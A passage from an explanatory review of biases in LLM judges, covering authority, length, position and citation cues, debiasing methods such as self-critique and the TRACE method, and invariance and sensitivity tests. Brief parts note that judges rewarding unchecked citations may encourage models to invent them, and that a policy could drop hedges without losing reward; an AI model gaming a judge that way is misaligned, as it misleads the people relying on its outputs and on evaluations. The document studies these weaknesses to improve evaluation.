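Llama 3.3 70B rewrote both answers in each new item. In one authority item, the question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one claims that "Sokolov et al." documented phones dying. Yin and colleagues read 50 items from each new set and found that the rewriting had preserved the facts.

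These biases were new to the critic but not to researchers. The 12 that Zhou and colleagues put in JudgeBiasBench include all three.

### A warning before the verdict or a critique after it

The study's standard prompt already tells the judge to avoid "any potential bias". The first fix, bias-aware prompting, adds a warning that describes the specific bias in the test set. For authority bias, the warning states that fake citations don't make an answer more correct and that an answer that sounds casual or unsure may still be right.

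The second fix, self-debiasing, takes three calls instead of one. The judge first gives a verdict with the standard prompt. It then reads that verdict alongside a definition of the bias and reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict. Finally, it judges the pair again with this critique in its prompt.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for position, where it gives the share of pairs whose verdict stayed the same after the answers swapped places.

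| Judge | Method | Length | Position | Majority | Tone | Authority | Confidence | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard prompt | 94.0 | 87.4 | 95.4 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| | Warning | 95.2 | 85.6 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| | Self-critique | 98.6 | 91.8 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| | Trained critic | 97.8 | 82.0 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
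| gpt-oss-120b | Standard prompt | 95.0 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| | Warning | 94.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| | Self-critique | 95.8 | 78.2 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| | Trained critic | 97.2 | 76.2 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Standard prompt | 76.4 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| | Warning | 75.4 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 81.2 | 74.8 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
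| | Self-critique | 91.6 | 87.8 | 96.2 | 82.5 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| | Trained critic | 89.4 | 60.4 | 92.6 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 91.6 | 88.6 |

Self-critique beat the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by as much as 15.2 points for Gemma on length. Some of the gains are tiny (Claude's on confidence is two items out of 500), but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance. If the fix did nothing and the comparisons were independent, 20 or more gains in 21 would occur about once in 95,000 tries. The comparisons share judges and questions, so the true probability is higher.

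The warning helped in 13 combinations, made no difference in one and hurt slightly in seven. It helped most with authority bias, raising accuracy by 12 to 24 points. Of the 106 authority items that Claude first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28. In its critiques, Claude often recognised that a citation was fake but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased. For example, one question was about what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. Claude called the paper fraudulent, but reasoned that the judge could have picked the answer citing it because that answer addressed the question more directly.

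### The critic trained on four biases

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained the critic, RBD-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. It takes a judge's verdict, predicts whether a bias caused it, and writes an explanation that the judge receives before judging again.

To create training data, *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* first ran judges on two versions of each item, one with a cue and one without. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger reasoning model then explained whether each verdict was biased, and the paper kept only the explanations that reached the right conclusion. An appendix lists 450 training examples on length, 416 on position, 408 on majority claims and 395 on tone.

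Yang and colleagues made their length test extreme by cutting the right answers to bare numbers, which average about 2 tokens (words or parts of words), while the wrong answers average 139. RBD-8B raised eight judges' accuracy on these items by an average of 37 points. When they tested the same bias on material from LLMBar and JudgeBench, the average gains were only 1.0 and 2.1 points. A 14-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by 11.1 and 6.8 points. RBD-8B therefore seems to transfer poorly even to new questions with a familiar bias.

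On the three new biases, RBD-8B made results worse in 5 of 9 cases, but those losses were only 1.0 to 2.6 points, while all three judges improved on authority by 2.4 to 10.8 points. Its worst failure was on position bias, which was in its training data. Consistency fell for every judge, and Gemma's dropped from 83.7% to 60.4%. RBD-8B was trained on verdicts from older judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its feedback may not suit newer ones, and this may be a bigger problem than unfamiliar biases.

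### Nobody checked the judges without a planted cue

Yin and colleagues measured accuracy only on items with a planted cue, and the cue always favoured the wrong answer. They reported only consistency for the position items, which have no such cue. The study therefore can't rule out over-correction, in which a judge marks an answer down because the cue favours it, as Zhou and colleagues' retrained judges seemed to do.

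They argue that Claude's self-critique didn't over-correct for authority, because it didn't turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. That argument doesn't work, because a judge that had become biased against citations would do better on this set.

Yang and colleagues tested their own critics for this problem. They built one set in which the longer answer is always right and another in which the majority is always right. A critic trained only on yes-or-no labels misclassified most of these items, including every item in the length set. The critic trained on explanations performed well. The same kind of test would show whether the warning and the self-critique over-correct.

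### Does naming the bias give away the answer?

The authority warning mentions fake citations and unsure answers. Llama had written the wrong answers with fake citations and made the right ones sound casual or unsure, so the warning almost tells the judge which answer to pick. In ordinary use, a developer wouldn't know which cue was present in a given pair, or which answer it favoured.

Self-critique is less open to this objection, because a developer can ask for it in general terms. Yin and colleagues tried two such versions with Claude. In one, they asked whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. In the other, they defined all seven biases without revealing which one applied. Averaged over the seven sets, naming the bias raised Claude's score by 3.1 points, defining all seven raised it by 2.1, and asking the general question raised it by 1.8.

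The general question worked as well as naming the bias for position and tone. For length, it raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named the bias. Yin and colleagues call the general version nearly as effective, which seems generous given that it lost over 40% of the average gain. Still, some of the benefit doesn't depend on naming the bias, at least for Claude. They didn't test the general versions on the two weaker judges.

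The objection is stronger against the warning. The closest thing to a general warning in the study is the standard prompt's instruction to avoid bias. Gemma scored 51.0% on authority with that prompt, about the same as guessing, and 74.8% with the specific description.

All seven biases are well known, so even the general critique may draw on what Claude learned about them in training. A harder test would use biases that nobody had listed.

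### Searching for unlisted biases

BiasScope, the automatic search by Lai and colleagues, works in rounds:

1. It starts from seven known biases. A helper model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answers in RewardBench to display one of these biases, while trying to keep their meaning.
2. The judge under test compares the answers and explains its verdicts. When it is wrong, it has to justify its choice in more detail, which tends to bring out more of the faulty reasoning.
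3. The helper reads the explanations, names any bias it finds and merges duplicates.
4. To confirm a new bias, the helper rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to display it. If the judge makes more errors than before, the bias joins the list for the next round.

In at most four rounds, the search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. On average, the rewrites raised error rates by 6.9 points. Some of the biases, such as a preference for novel ideas over equally effective conventional ones, are missing from the usual lists. But the totals include near-duplicates. The list for Qwen3-8B has separate entries for "elaboration", "explanation", "educational value" and "educational" bias, which all describe a preference for detail.

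The rule for confirming a bias is also too lenient, because any rise in errors counts. "Moral licensing", in which ethical caveats seem to excuse harmful advice, was confirmed when Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The same judge's error rate on *unedited* pairs ranged from 36.6% to 37.1% across rounds. The rewrites also sometimes corrected a wrong answer. In a sample, the share of pairs whose two answers agreed rose from 6.6% to 8.5%. That increase alone could explain such a small effect.

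Larger effects, such as the 10-point rise for elaboration, are more convincing, but length may account for much of them. In a separate check on RewardBench, rewritten answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewrites back to about the original length, the error rate was only 27.9%. But cutting an answer can also remove the planted cue or make the answer look worse, so this check can't cleanly separate the effect of length from that of the cue.

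Developers can use the discovered biases to build a fix. Lai and colleagues trained two judges on data containing them, and the trained judges' error rates on RewardBench were about a point lower than those of the untrained judges. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because they had also searched RewardBench to find the biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used a somewhat better test. It searched 50 pairs scored by one reward model, identified six possible biases and retrained three reward models to resist them. All three then scored better on JudgeBiasBench, which uses a list of biases from other researchers, though the two lists may overlap.

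### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used their search to make a harder version of JudgeBench. They took all 620 original pairs, including those built from Claude's answers, and rewrote each wrong answer ten times, each time to show a different bias found in a small Qwen model. Of the 6,200 resulting pairs, they kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 pairs in which the two answers had the same outcome, leaving 1,178.

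| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

These increases don't measure bias alone, because keeping only the pairs that fooled Qwen3-32B also selects hard questions, which other judges might get wrong even without a cue. A fairer comparison would run each judge on the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs. The five judges are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

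JudgeBench-Pro is still useful for testing a fix if the developer didn't look at the benchmark while building it. But like Yin and colleagues' test sets, it can't reveal over-correction, because the cue is always on the wrong answer.

### A test with held-out biases

Testing a fix on new data doesn't show whether it works on biases it was not built for. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that adjusts a reward model for each new dataset without anyone specifying which bias is present. The fix raised five reward models' accuracy on JudgeBiasBench by an average of 6.9 points. But it chooses from a fixed list of features, such as length and confidence, so it has no correction for a bias that isn't on the list.

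A test that could separate a general fix from a list of corrections would have four steps:

1. Group the biases by the cue they respond to. Length, elaboration and explanation belong together, because a fix developed on one would probably help with the others.
2. Develop the fix with one group left out, then freeze it. Repeat until each group has been the one left out.
3. Make three versions of every pair in the held-out group: one with a neutral rewrite, one with the cue on the wrong answer, and one with the cue on the right answer.
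4. Run the judge with no fix, with the frozen fix, with a prompt that names the held-out bias, and with a prompt that names an irrelevant one.

Suppose a judge with no fix gets 80% of the neutral pairs right, 65% with the cue on the wrong answer and 90% with it on the right answer. If a fix changes these figures to 80%, 78% and 82%, the judge now mostly ignores the cue, even though the fix did not target it. If a second fix changes them to 78%, 88% and 66% instead, the judge now penalises answers that contain the cue. The second fix would still look better on all the test sets that plant cues only on wrong answers.

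The other prompts help explain a gain. If accuracy improves only when the prompt names the right bias, most of the gain comes from the hint. If naming an irrelevant bias helps just as much, the judge may be benefiting from thinking again. The pairs should also include some with moderate differences in quality, since a fix can make the judge worse at detecting them.

With seven groups of biases, this design gives only seven held-out results, however many pairs each group contains. Running an automatic search on the judge after freezing the fix could add biases that the developer could not have prepared for. The search would need a stricter rule than BiasScope's, such as requiring each cue to cause significantly more errors than a neutral rewrite, with a correction for the number of candidates tried.

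## TraceJudgeBench, a test of what a fix costs

Most tests of a bias fix measure how far the bias fell. TraceJudgeBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in September 2026, also measures the judge's resolution, meaning its ability to pick the better answer when the difference is only moderate.

TraceJudgeBench is about citations, which LLM judges tend to overrate. The strictest instruction to ignore citations removed the bias completely, but it also cut GPT-5.5's success rate on moderate differences from 100% to 2%.

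### How much citations sway a judge

Zhao and colleagues built 200 pairs of answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The two answers in each pair have the same content, except that one adds a block of sources repeating evidence already in the answer. GPT-5.5 judged the answer with the added sources better 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

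Length doesn't explain the preference, because all three judges chose the plain answer at least 92% of the time when the addition was padding instead of citations. When only source titles were added, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the titles in 58.8% of comparisons. When the added evidence had no source labels, GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer 83.8% of the time, so it seems to have treated the repetition as a fault unless a source was attached.

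A bias this large can distort a leaderboard. In a small tournament between four versions of a question-answering system, two versions gave the same full answers and differed only in whether they displayed citations. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the version with citations scored 98.2 out of 100 and the one without citations scored 66.6.

Judges don't always prefer more citations, though. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons between cited answers to scientific questions. Four open models all favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources, more strongly than human researchers did. But more citations had no significant effect on two of the models, and made a third, Skywork's judge, much less likely to choose an answer. Every answer in the data had at least one citation, so the study doesn't show how the models would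 treat an answer with none.

People can be misled too. In *Search Arena* (2025), users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as ones that supported its claims.

A judge that rewards citations without checking them might also encourage a model to invent them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had been post-trained, or tuned after their initial training on text. The study didn't vary the reward during training, so it can't show that the reward caused the increase.

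### The pairs and their correct verdicts

TraceJudgeBench has three main kinds of pair, plus a group of "soft" pairs in which the difference is very small:

| Pairs | Number | Difference between the answers | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | 200 from HotpotQA, 200 from FinQA | One displays citations | Tie |
| Clear error | 150 | One gives a wrong final answer | The correct answer |
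| Moderate difference | 100 from HotpotQA, 50 from FinQA | Both give the right final answer, but the cited one omits a supporting step | The complete answer |
| Soft difference | 100 from HotpotQA | The cited one explains itself slightly less specifically | Usually a tie |

FinQA is a set of questions that require calculations from financial data. There are also 1,000 same-content pairs with more natural differences in wording.

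In one moderate pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers correctly say Coahuila, Mexico, and both give evidence about a group called the Mascogos. Only the plain answer explains how the Mascogos are connected to the Black Seminoles. Without that link, a reader can't tell why the evidence answers the question. In the FinQA pairs, the cited answer leaves out part of the calculation, such as the number to divide by.

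Two graduate students checked the HotpotQA moderate pairs without knowing the expected verdicts. Both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs and called the other nine ties. Two other people checked the FinQA pairs and agreed on 49 of 50. The labels are about as reliable as human preferences get, although the students' perfect agreement also suggests that the missing step was easy to spot.

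On the soft pairs, by contrast, both students preferred the plain answer in only one pair out of 100, and at least one of them called a tie in 96. GPT-5.5 chose the "worse" cited answer 50.5% of the time on the soft pairs under a plain prompt. This shows a preference for citations, but it doesn't show that citations made GPT-5.5 overlook a real fault, because the students rarely agreed that either answer was worse.

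### Five prompts, from no warning to a strict rule

Zhao and colleagues gave the judges five prompts of increasing strictness:

1. Plain: choose the better answer overall, or a tie if they are equally good.
2. Warning: don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited.
3. Ignore display: disregard citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information.
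4. Correctness first: judge correctness, then use the completeness of the support or the specificity of the reasoning to separate equally correct answers. Display must not count.
5. Strict: if both answers reach the same correct conclusion, call a tie, even if they differ in supporting detail or reasoning.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts in which each judge picked the complete answer in the HotpotQA moderate pairs. Each figure comes from 200 verdicts, because the judges saw every pair in both orders. The last column gives results for a two-step method described below.

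| Judge | Plain | Warning | Ignore display | Correctness first | Strict | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 96.5 |

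Nearly all the remaining verdicts were ties. The judges almost never chose the incomplete answer, whichever prompt they had.

With the plain prompt (first column), every judge picked the complete answer at least 99.5% of the time, even though the incomplete one displayed citations. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of same-content pairs, but almost never when that answer was missing a step. This suggests that its citation bias works mostly as a tiebreaker. On the moderate pairs, the stricter prompts therefore had almost no errors to correct and could do little except lower accuracy.

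The bias would still be worth fixing in a judge used for training, where it would favour answers with citations over equally good answers without them, but the fix shouldn't do more harm than the bias did.

The mild warning in the second prompt may be enough in some cases. On the soft pairs, it reduced how often the three commercial judges chose the cited answer from 50.5%, 10.0% and 24.5% to zero, while their success on the moderate pairs stayed at 96.5% or above. Zhao and colleagues' published results for the same-content pairs don't include this prompt, so it isn't clear whether the warning also works there.

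The fourth prompt, which put correctness first, seems to have worked for GPT-5.5 with almost no downside. In direct comparisons between the two tournament systems with the same full answers, it cut wins for the cited version from 371 in 400 to 2, and GPT-5.5 still scored 99.0% on the moderate pairs. Claude's citation wins fell from 147 to zero, but 28.5% of its verdicts on the moderate pairs were ties. A developer can't assume that a prompt tuned on one judge will suit another.

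### Why simpler tests would have passed the strict prompt

With the strict prompt, all three commercial judges called a tie in every verdict on the same-content pairs. A developer who tested only those pairs would conclude that the bias was gone, but a program that always printed "tie" would get the same result.

Adding pairs with a clear error would catch that program but probably not the strict prompt, which still tells the judge to prefer a more correct answer. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy of at least 93% on clear errors. The detailed figures behind that claim come from the two-step method, which scored 97.7% with GPT-5.5, 98.0% with Claude and 93.0% with DeepSeek. Results for the strict prompt are in the paper's supplementary files.

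Those detailed figures also cover only pairs in which the plain answer is right. The benchmark includes reversed pairs, where the cited answer is right. Developers need the reversed pairs to detect over-correction, because the cited answer is always the weaker one in the moderate pairs.

### Did the strict prompt simply get what it asked for?

Under the strict fifth prompt, judges must declare a tie whenever two answers reach the same correct conclusion, so a tie is the right verdict on every moderate pair. An obvious objection to the 2.0% figure is therefore that GPT-5.5 just followed instructions better than the other judges. Zhao and colleagues accept this, call the prompt a stress test, and don't recommend using it.

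They reply that some judges lost resolution before that point. The fourth prompt explicitly allows the judge to use completeness of support as a tiebreaker, so the complete answer is still the correct choice. Claude picked it only 71.5% of the time, DeepSeek 79.0% and Gemma 43.0%. These losses are far too large to be chance. The judges may have treated the warning about evidence display as a reason to disregard the evidence itself.

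This reply is convincing for those judges on the HotpotQA pairs, but the loss isn't universal. On the FinQA pairs, Claude scored 94% with the fourth prompt, about the same as with the milder ones, while DeepSeek fell to 46%. Claude scored 91% on FinQA with a reworded version of the fourth prompt. When another rewording required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude called a tie every time. The most important factor is therefore whether the prompt lets the quality of the reasoning break a tie, though even a prompt that allows this can fail with some judges.

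Claude's ties also depended on the order of the answers. With the fourth prompt, it called 57 ties in 200 verdicts, spread over 42 pairs, so it must have tied 15 pairs in both orders and 27 in only one. For those 27, it picked the complete answer in the other order. If a developer ran both orders and counted a win plus a tie as a win, Claude would get 85 of the 100 pairs right.

### Three meanings of a tie

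The same verdict can be right or wrong depending on the pair, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish three cases.

On a same-content pair, a tie is correct. The judge has looked past the citations and found nothing else to separate the answers.

On a soft pair, a tie can reasonably express uncertainty, because people can't agree on a winner either. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found more generally that people call more ties when the preference between the two sides is weak. With the third and fourth prompts, the commercial judges' verdicts on soft pairs agreed with the human ones 94% to 96% of the time. However, this is weak evidence of good calibration, since a judge that always called a tie would agree about as often.

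On a moderate pair, a tie usually means that the judge can no longer tell the two apart. People found nine of the pairs too close to call, but Claude's ties mostly fell on other pairs. With the fourth prompt, Claude called 42 ties, and people had also called a tie on only 5 of those pairs. If Claude had picked 42 pairs at random, about 4 would have matched. DeepSeek did little better, with 5 matches in 33 ties, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

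Developers should therefore count ties separately for each kind of pair, since an overall tie rate doesn't show whether the judge declared ties on the right pairs.

When a judge has to choose an answer, wrong ties can lead it to choose a worse one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that can tell them apart picks the first. If it ties all four, it picks at random and the expected quality is 0.74.

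Landesberg then measured the loss on 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 scoring each of four answers from 0 to 100. It gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers, and choosing its top-scored answer captured only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, including many that it had scored equally, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. This shows that ties can hide differences that the judge can detect. But coarse scoring caused the original ties, so the result doesn't measure the loss from a bias fix.

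### Removing the citations before judging

A developer can remove citations instead of telling a judge to ignore them. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents that write long research reports. It cleans up citation formatting before the judge scores a report's quality, because long or complex citations can distort the score, and then checks separately whether the cited pages support the claims. *FS-Researcher* (2026), which describes one such agent, follows the same procedure.

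Zhao and colleagues' two-step method, TRACE, goes further:

1. The judge model reads both answers and turns each into a record with fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. It leaves out source titles, reference numbers and other signs of citation.
2. In a second call, the model compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

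With this method, each of the five judges picked the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of moderate pairs. On the same-content pairs, the three commercial judges called a tie every time. In the tournament, GPT-5.5 scored the plain and cited versions of the full system at 83.0 and 83.2, so its 32-point preference almost disappeared.

The choice of fields is essential. An earlier version of TRACE kept only what mattered for correctness and could discard the missing step along with the citations. The method can also introduce errors. When DeepSeek compared the two full systems, it chose the cited version 4 times in 400 with the plain prompt and 23 times with TRACE.

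TRACE uses about four times as many tokens as a single verdict and costs five to six times as much. At the prices Zhao and colleagues paid for GPT-5.5, 1,000 comparisons with TRACE cost $18.60 to $21.60. A million comparisons for a training run would cost roughly $20,000, compared with about $3,500 for single verdicts.

### Which step does the judging?

The record has a field for missing support. In the Black Seminoles example, the first step might record there that the cited answer doesn't connect the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles. Most of the judging would then be done, and the second step would only have to identify which record lists a fault. Zhao and colleagues concede that the first step may do part of the assessment and that their results can't separate its contribution from the second step's.

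This weakens the explanation that hiding the citations restored the judge's resolution, though it doesn't make the verdicts wrong. The judges could already find the missing step with the plain prompt. TRACE may work because judges using it have to write down missing support and are never told to discount that missing support. To test this, a developer could keep the citations in the records, or remove the missing-support field, and see which change lowers the score.

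A study of a different task suggests that writing things down does help judges. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges could tell when an AI-written clinical note left out a fact from the consultation. Eight ordinary judge designs were close to chance. Even when the researchers compared a judge's scores for the flawed note and a complete copy, the best design scored the flawed note lower only 63% of the time. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the separate yes-or-no checks for the rest.

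Fox and colleagues also found a cheaper version, a single prompt that told the judge to list and check the facts in one call. It detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions, compared with 24.6% for the method with separate calls, at about a tenth of the cost. But it also raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes, up from 2.7%. Zhao and colleagues didn't try a one-call version of TRACE. It might avoid much of the extra cost, though it would leave the citations in the judge's view.

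Removing the display also can't help when something else caused the error. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student maths solutions that a judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard style without changing their logic. The judge still badly misgraded 64 of them.

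## Testing whether a judge notices when the substance changes

Zhao and colleagues showed that a bias fix can make a judge lose resolution, but TraceJudgeBench covers only one cue and mostly one kind of flaw. In August 2026, other researchers published a study of construct validity, meaning whether a judge measures the quality it is supposed to. They defined two measures that a developer could apply to any judge and any criterion. The judges they tested rarely changed a verdict when only the wording changed, but also missed about two thirds of the changes in substance.

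### Invariance and sensitivity

The test makes a small edit to a text and compares the judge's verdicts before and after:

S = verdicts that stay the same / edits that should not change the verdict

R = verdicts that change / edits that should change the verdict

S is the judge's invariance and R is its sensitivity. Both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal judge would score 1 on both.

Neither S nor R means much alone. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, and a judge whose verdict changes after every edit has the reverse. Averaging the two doesn't help, because both of these judges average 0.5, as does one that tosses a coin each time. An average of 0.65 could come from a judge that scores 0.65 on both measures, or from one with an S of 0.95 that misses 65% of the changes in substance.

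Real judges can come close to these extremes. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,884 edits that made an answer worse and 516 that did not change its quality. When Llama 3 70B had a reference answer, it withheld a perfect score from at least 95% of the worsened answers in every category, but also from 87% of the answers whose quality had not changed.

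They also measured what happened when GPT-4 Turbo, which scored one answer at a time, received a rubric:

| Measure | Plain prompt | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| S, harmless rewrites | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| R, writing flaws | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| R, factual errors | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| R, ignored instructions | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| R, reasoning errors | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With the rubric, the judge's scores were much steadier, but it detected changes in substance much less often. For factual errors, the average of S and R rose from 0.585 to 0.615, so a developer who looked only at the average would have counted the rubric as an improvement. The rubric used a three-point scale, which may have hidden small differences, but a five-point scale helped only slightly.

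Doddapaneni and colleagues measured sensitivity two years before the August study, whose researchers write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured it before. Two toolkits, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) and *MAWILE* (2026), also combine edits that should change a verdict with edits that should not. The August study adds smaller edits, human decisions about which edits matter, and a fairer way to compare judges.

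### Edits to scientific claims

The judges had to assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If the evidence supports "results suggest M may reduce noise", then "M reduces noise" goes too far because it drops "results suggest" and "may". The researchers used seven kinds of edit that should change the verdict. Four make a claim broader, for example by replacing "some" with "all", and three make it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Five other kinds, such as adding bold type or reordering clauses, should not change the verdict.

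One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked that the facts were unchanged. Three people then decided whether one version of each sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which version was the edit.

People needed to make this decision because a test filtered by a model would contain only changes that a model can already recognize as widening the claim. In an earlier version of the study, the checking model also had to agree that the edit had widened the claim. It checked 12 edits that made a claim more certain and rejected all of them, each time identifying the change but classing it as unimportant.

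Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to change the substance and 96 of the 190 that were meant to leave it unchanged. The researchers discarded two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, padding and elaboration, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether they changed the claim. Some of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The study's S therefore covers formatting, tone and word order, but not length, so it can't be used to test whether a fix for length bias worked.

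### Seven judges at matched invariance

The judges graded each sentence, and a cut-off turned the grades into verdicts. If few edits push a grade across the cut-off, the judge will have a high S and a low R. One judge could therefore look more sensitive than another only because its cut-off made all its verdicts less stable. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers chose for each one the cut-off that gave the highest R while keeping S at 0.90 or above.

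| Judge | S | R, all edits | R, broader claims | R, more certain claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
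| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

A judge that changed its verdicts at random, regardless of the edit, would have an R of 1 − S, which is 0.055 at the average S. The judges did much better, but even Claude Haiku missed 44% of the changes in substance. Llama 4 Scout behaved almost like the judge that never changes its verdict.

When Claude Haiku graded the same sentence twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. This inconsistency probably explains little of its R, because it would also change verdicts after harmless edits, and only 8% of those verdicts changed.

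The matching is approximate. S ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. With 96 harmless edits, the margin of error at 0.906 is about 6 points, so some judges' true invariance could be below 0.90.

All seven judges are small or cheap models, so the results are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. Other weaknesses vary a lot with capability. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found strong length bias in cheap ones and none in frontier ones. Nobody has shown whether low sensitivity also disappears in frontier judges.

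### Broader claims and more certain claims

Judges noticed 38.3% of the edits that made a claim broader and 26.2% of those that made it more certain, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges noticed more of the broadening edits, though for Llama the difference was only 0.3 points. People found the two kinds about equally easy to recognise, with agreement of 90% and 89%. Both kinds also changed sentence length by similar amounts, so edit size doesn't explain the gap.

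The researchers had predicted this result because deleting a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no trace of what is missing. That would fit Fox and colleagues' finding that judges struggle to notice omissions in clinical notes. But omission can't be the whole explanation, because judges noticed 37.9% of edits that deleted a condition, such as the circumstances in which an effect was observed, and only 23.5% of edits that inserted an intensifier such as "substantially". Judges may give little weight to words about degree and certainty.

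If a judge like this supplied the reward in training, a policy could often drop its hedges without losing reward. The study didn't test this by training a policy.

### One criterion and seven kinds of edit

The study tested only overstatement, and a judge that overlooks a missing "may" could still be good at spotting a wrong sum. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that, with the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's R was 0.75 for reasoning errors but only 0.43 for writing flaws.

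Even for one criterion, R depends on the choice of edits. Across the seven judges, R averaged 0.210 for deleted hedges and 0.445 for stronger quantifiers, so the same judges would seem more than twice as sensitive in a test that used only stronger quantifiers as in one that used only deleted hedges. A developer can compare R before and after a fix on the same edits, but can't compare it with R from someone else's test.

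R also counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. A judge that rated the overstated claim better than the original would get credit for detecting the edit, so developers should check which way the verdicts moved.

A related test changes the rubric but not the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts usually stayed the same even when the rubric's meaning was reversed.

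### Do voting and panels raise R?

Two common remedies for unreliable judges are a majority vote over repeated runs of one model and a panel of different models. The August study predicted that both would raise S without raising R, and planned to add each to the comparison as an extra judge. The main text describes these tests as part of the experiment, but the appendix lists them as not yet run, and the study reports no results for them.

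Simple arithmetic suggests that voting could even make R worse. Suppose a judge notices a certain kind of flaw in 30% of runs, and its verdict changes after a harmless edit in 5% of runs. Assume that the runs are independent and that its verdict on the original text is stable. With three votes, the chance that at least two runs notice the flaw is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

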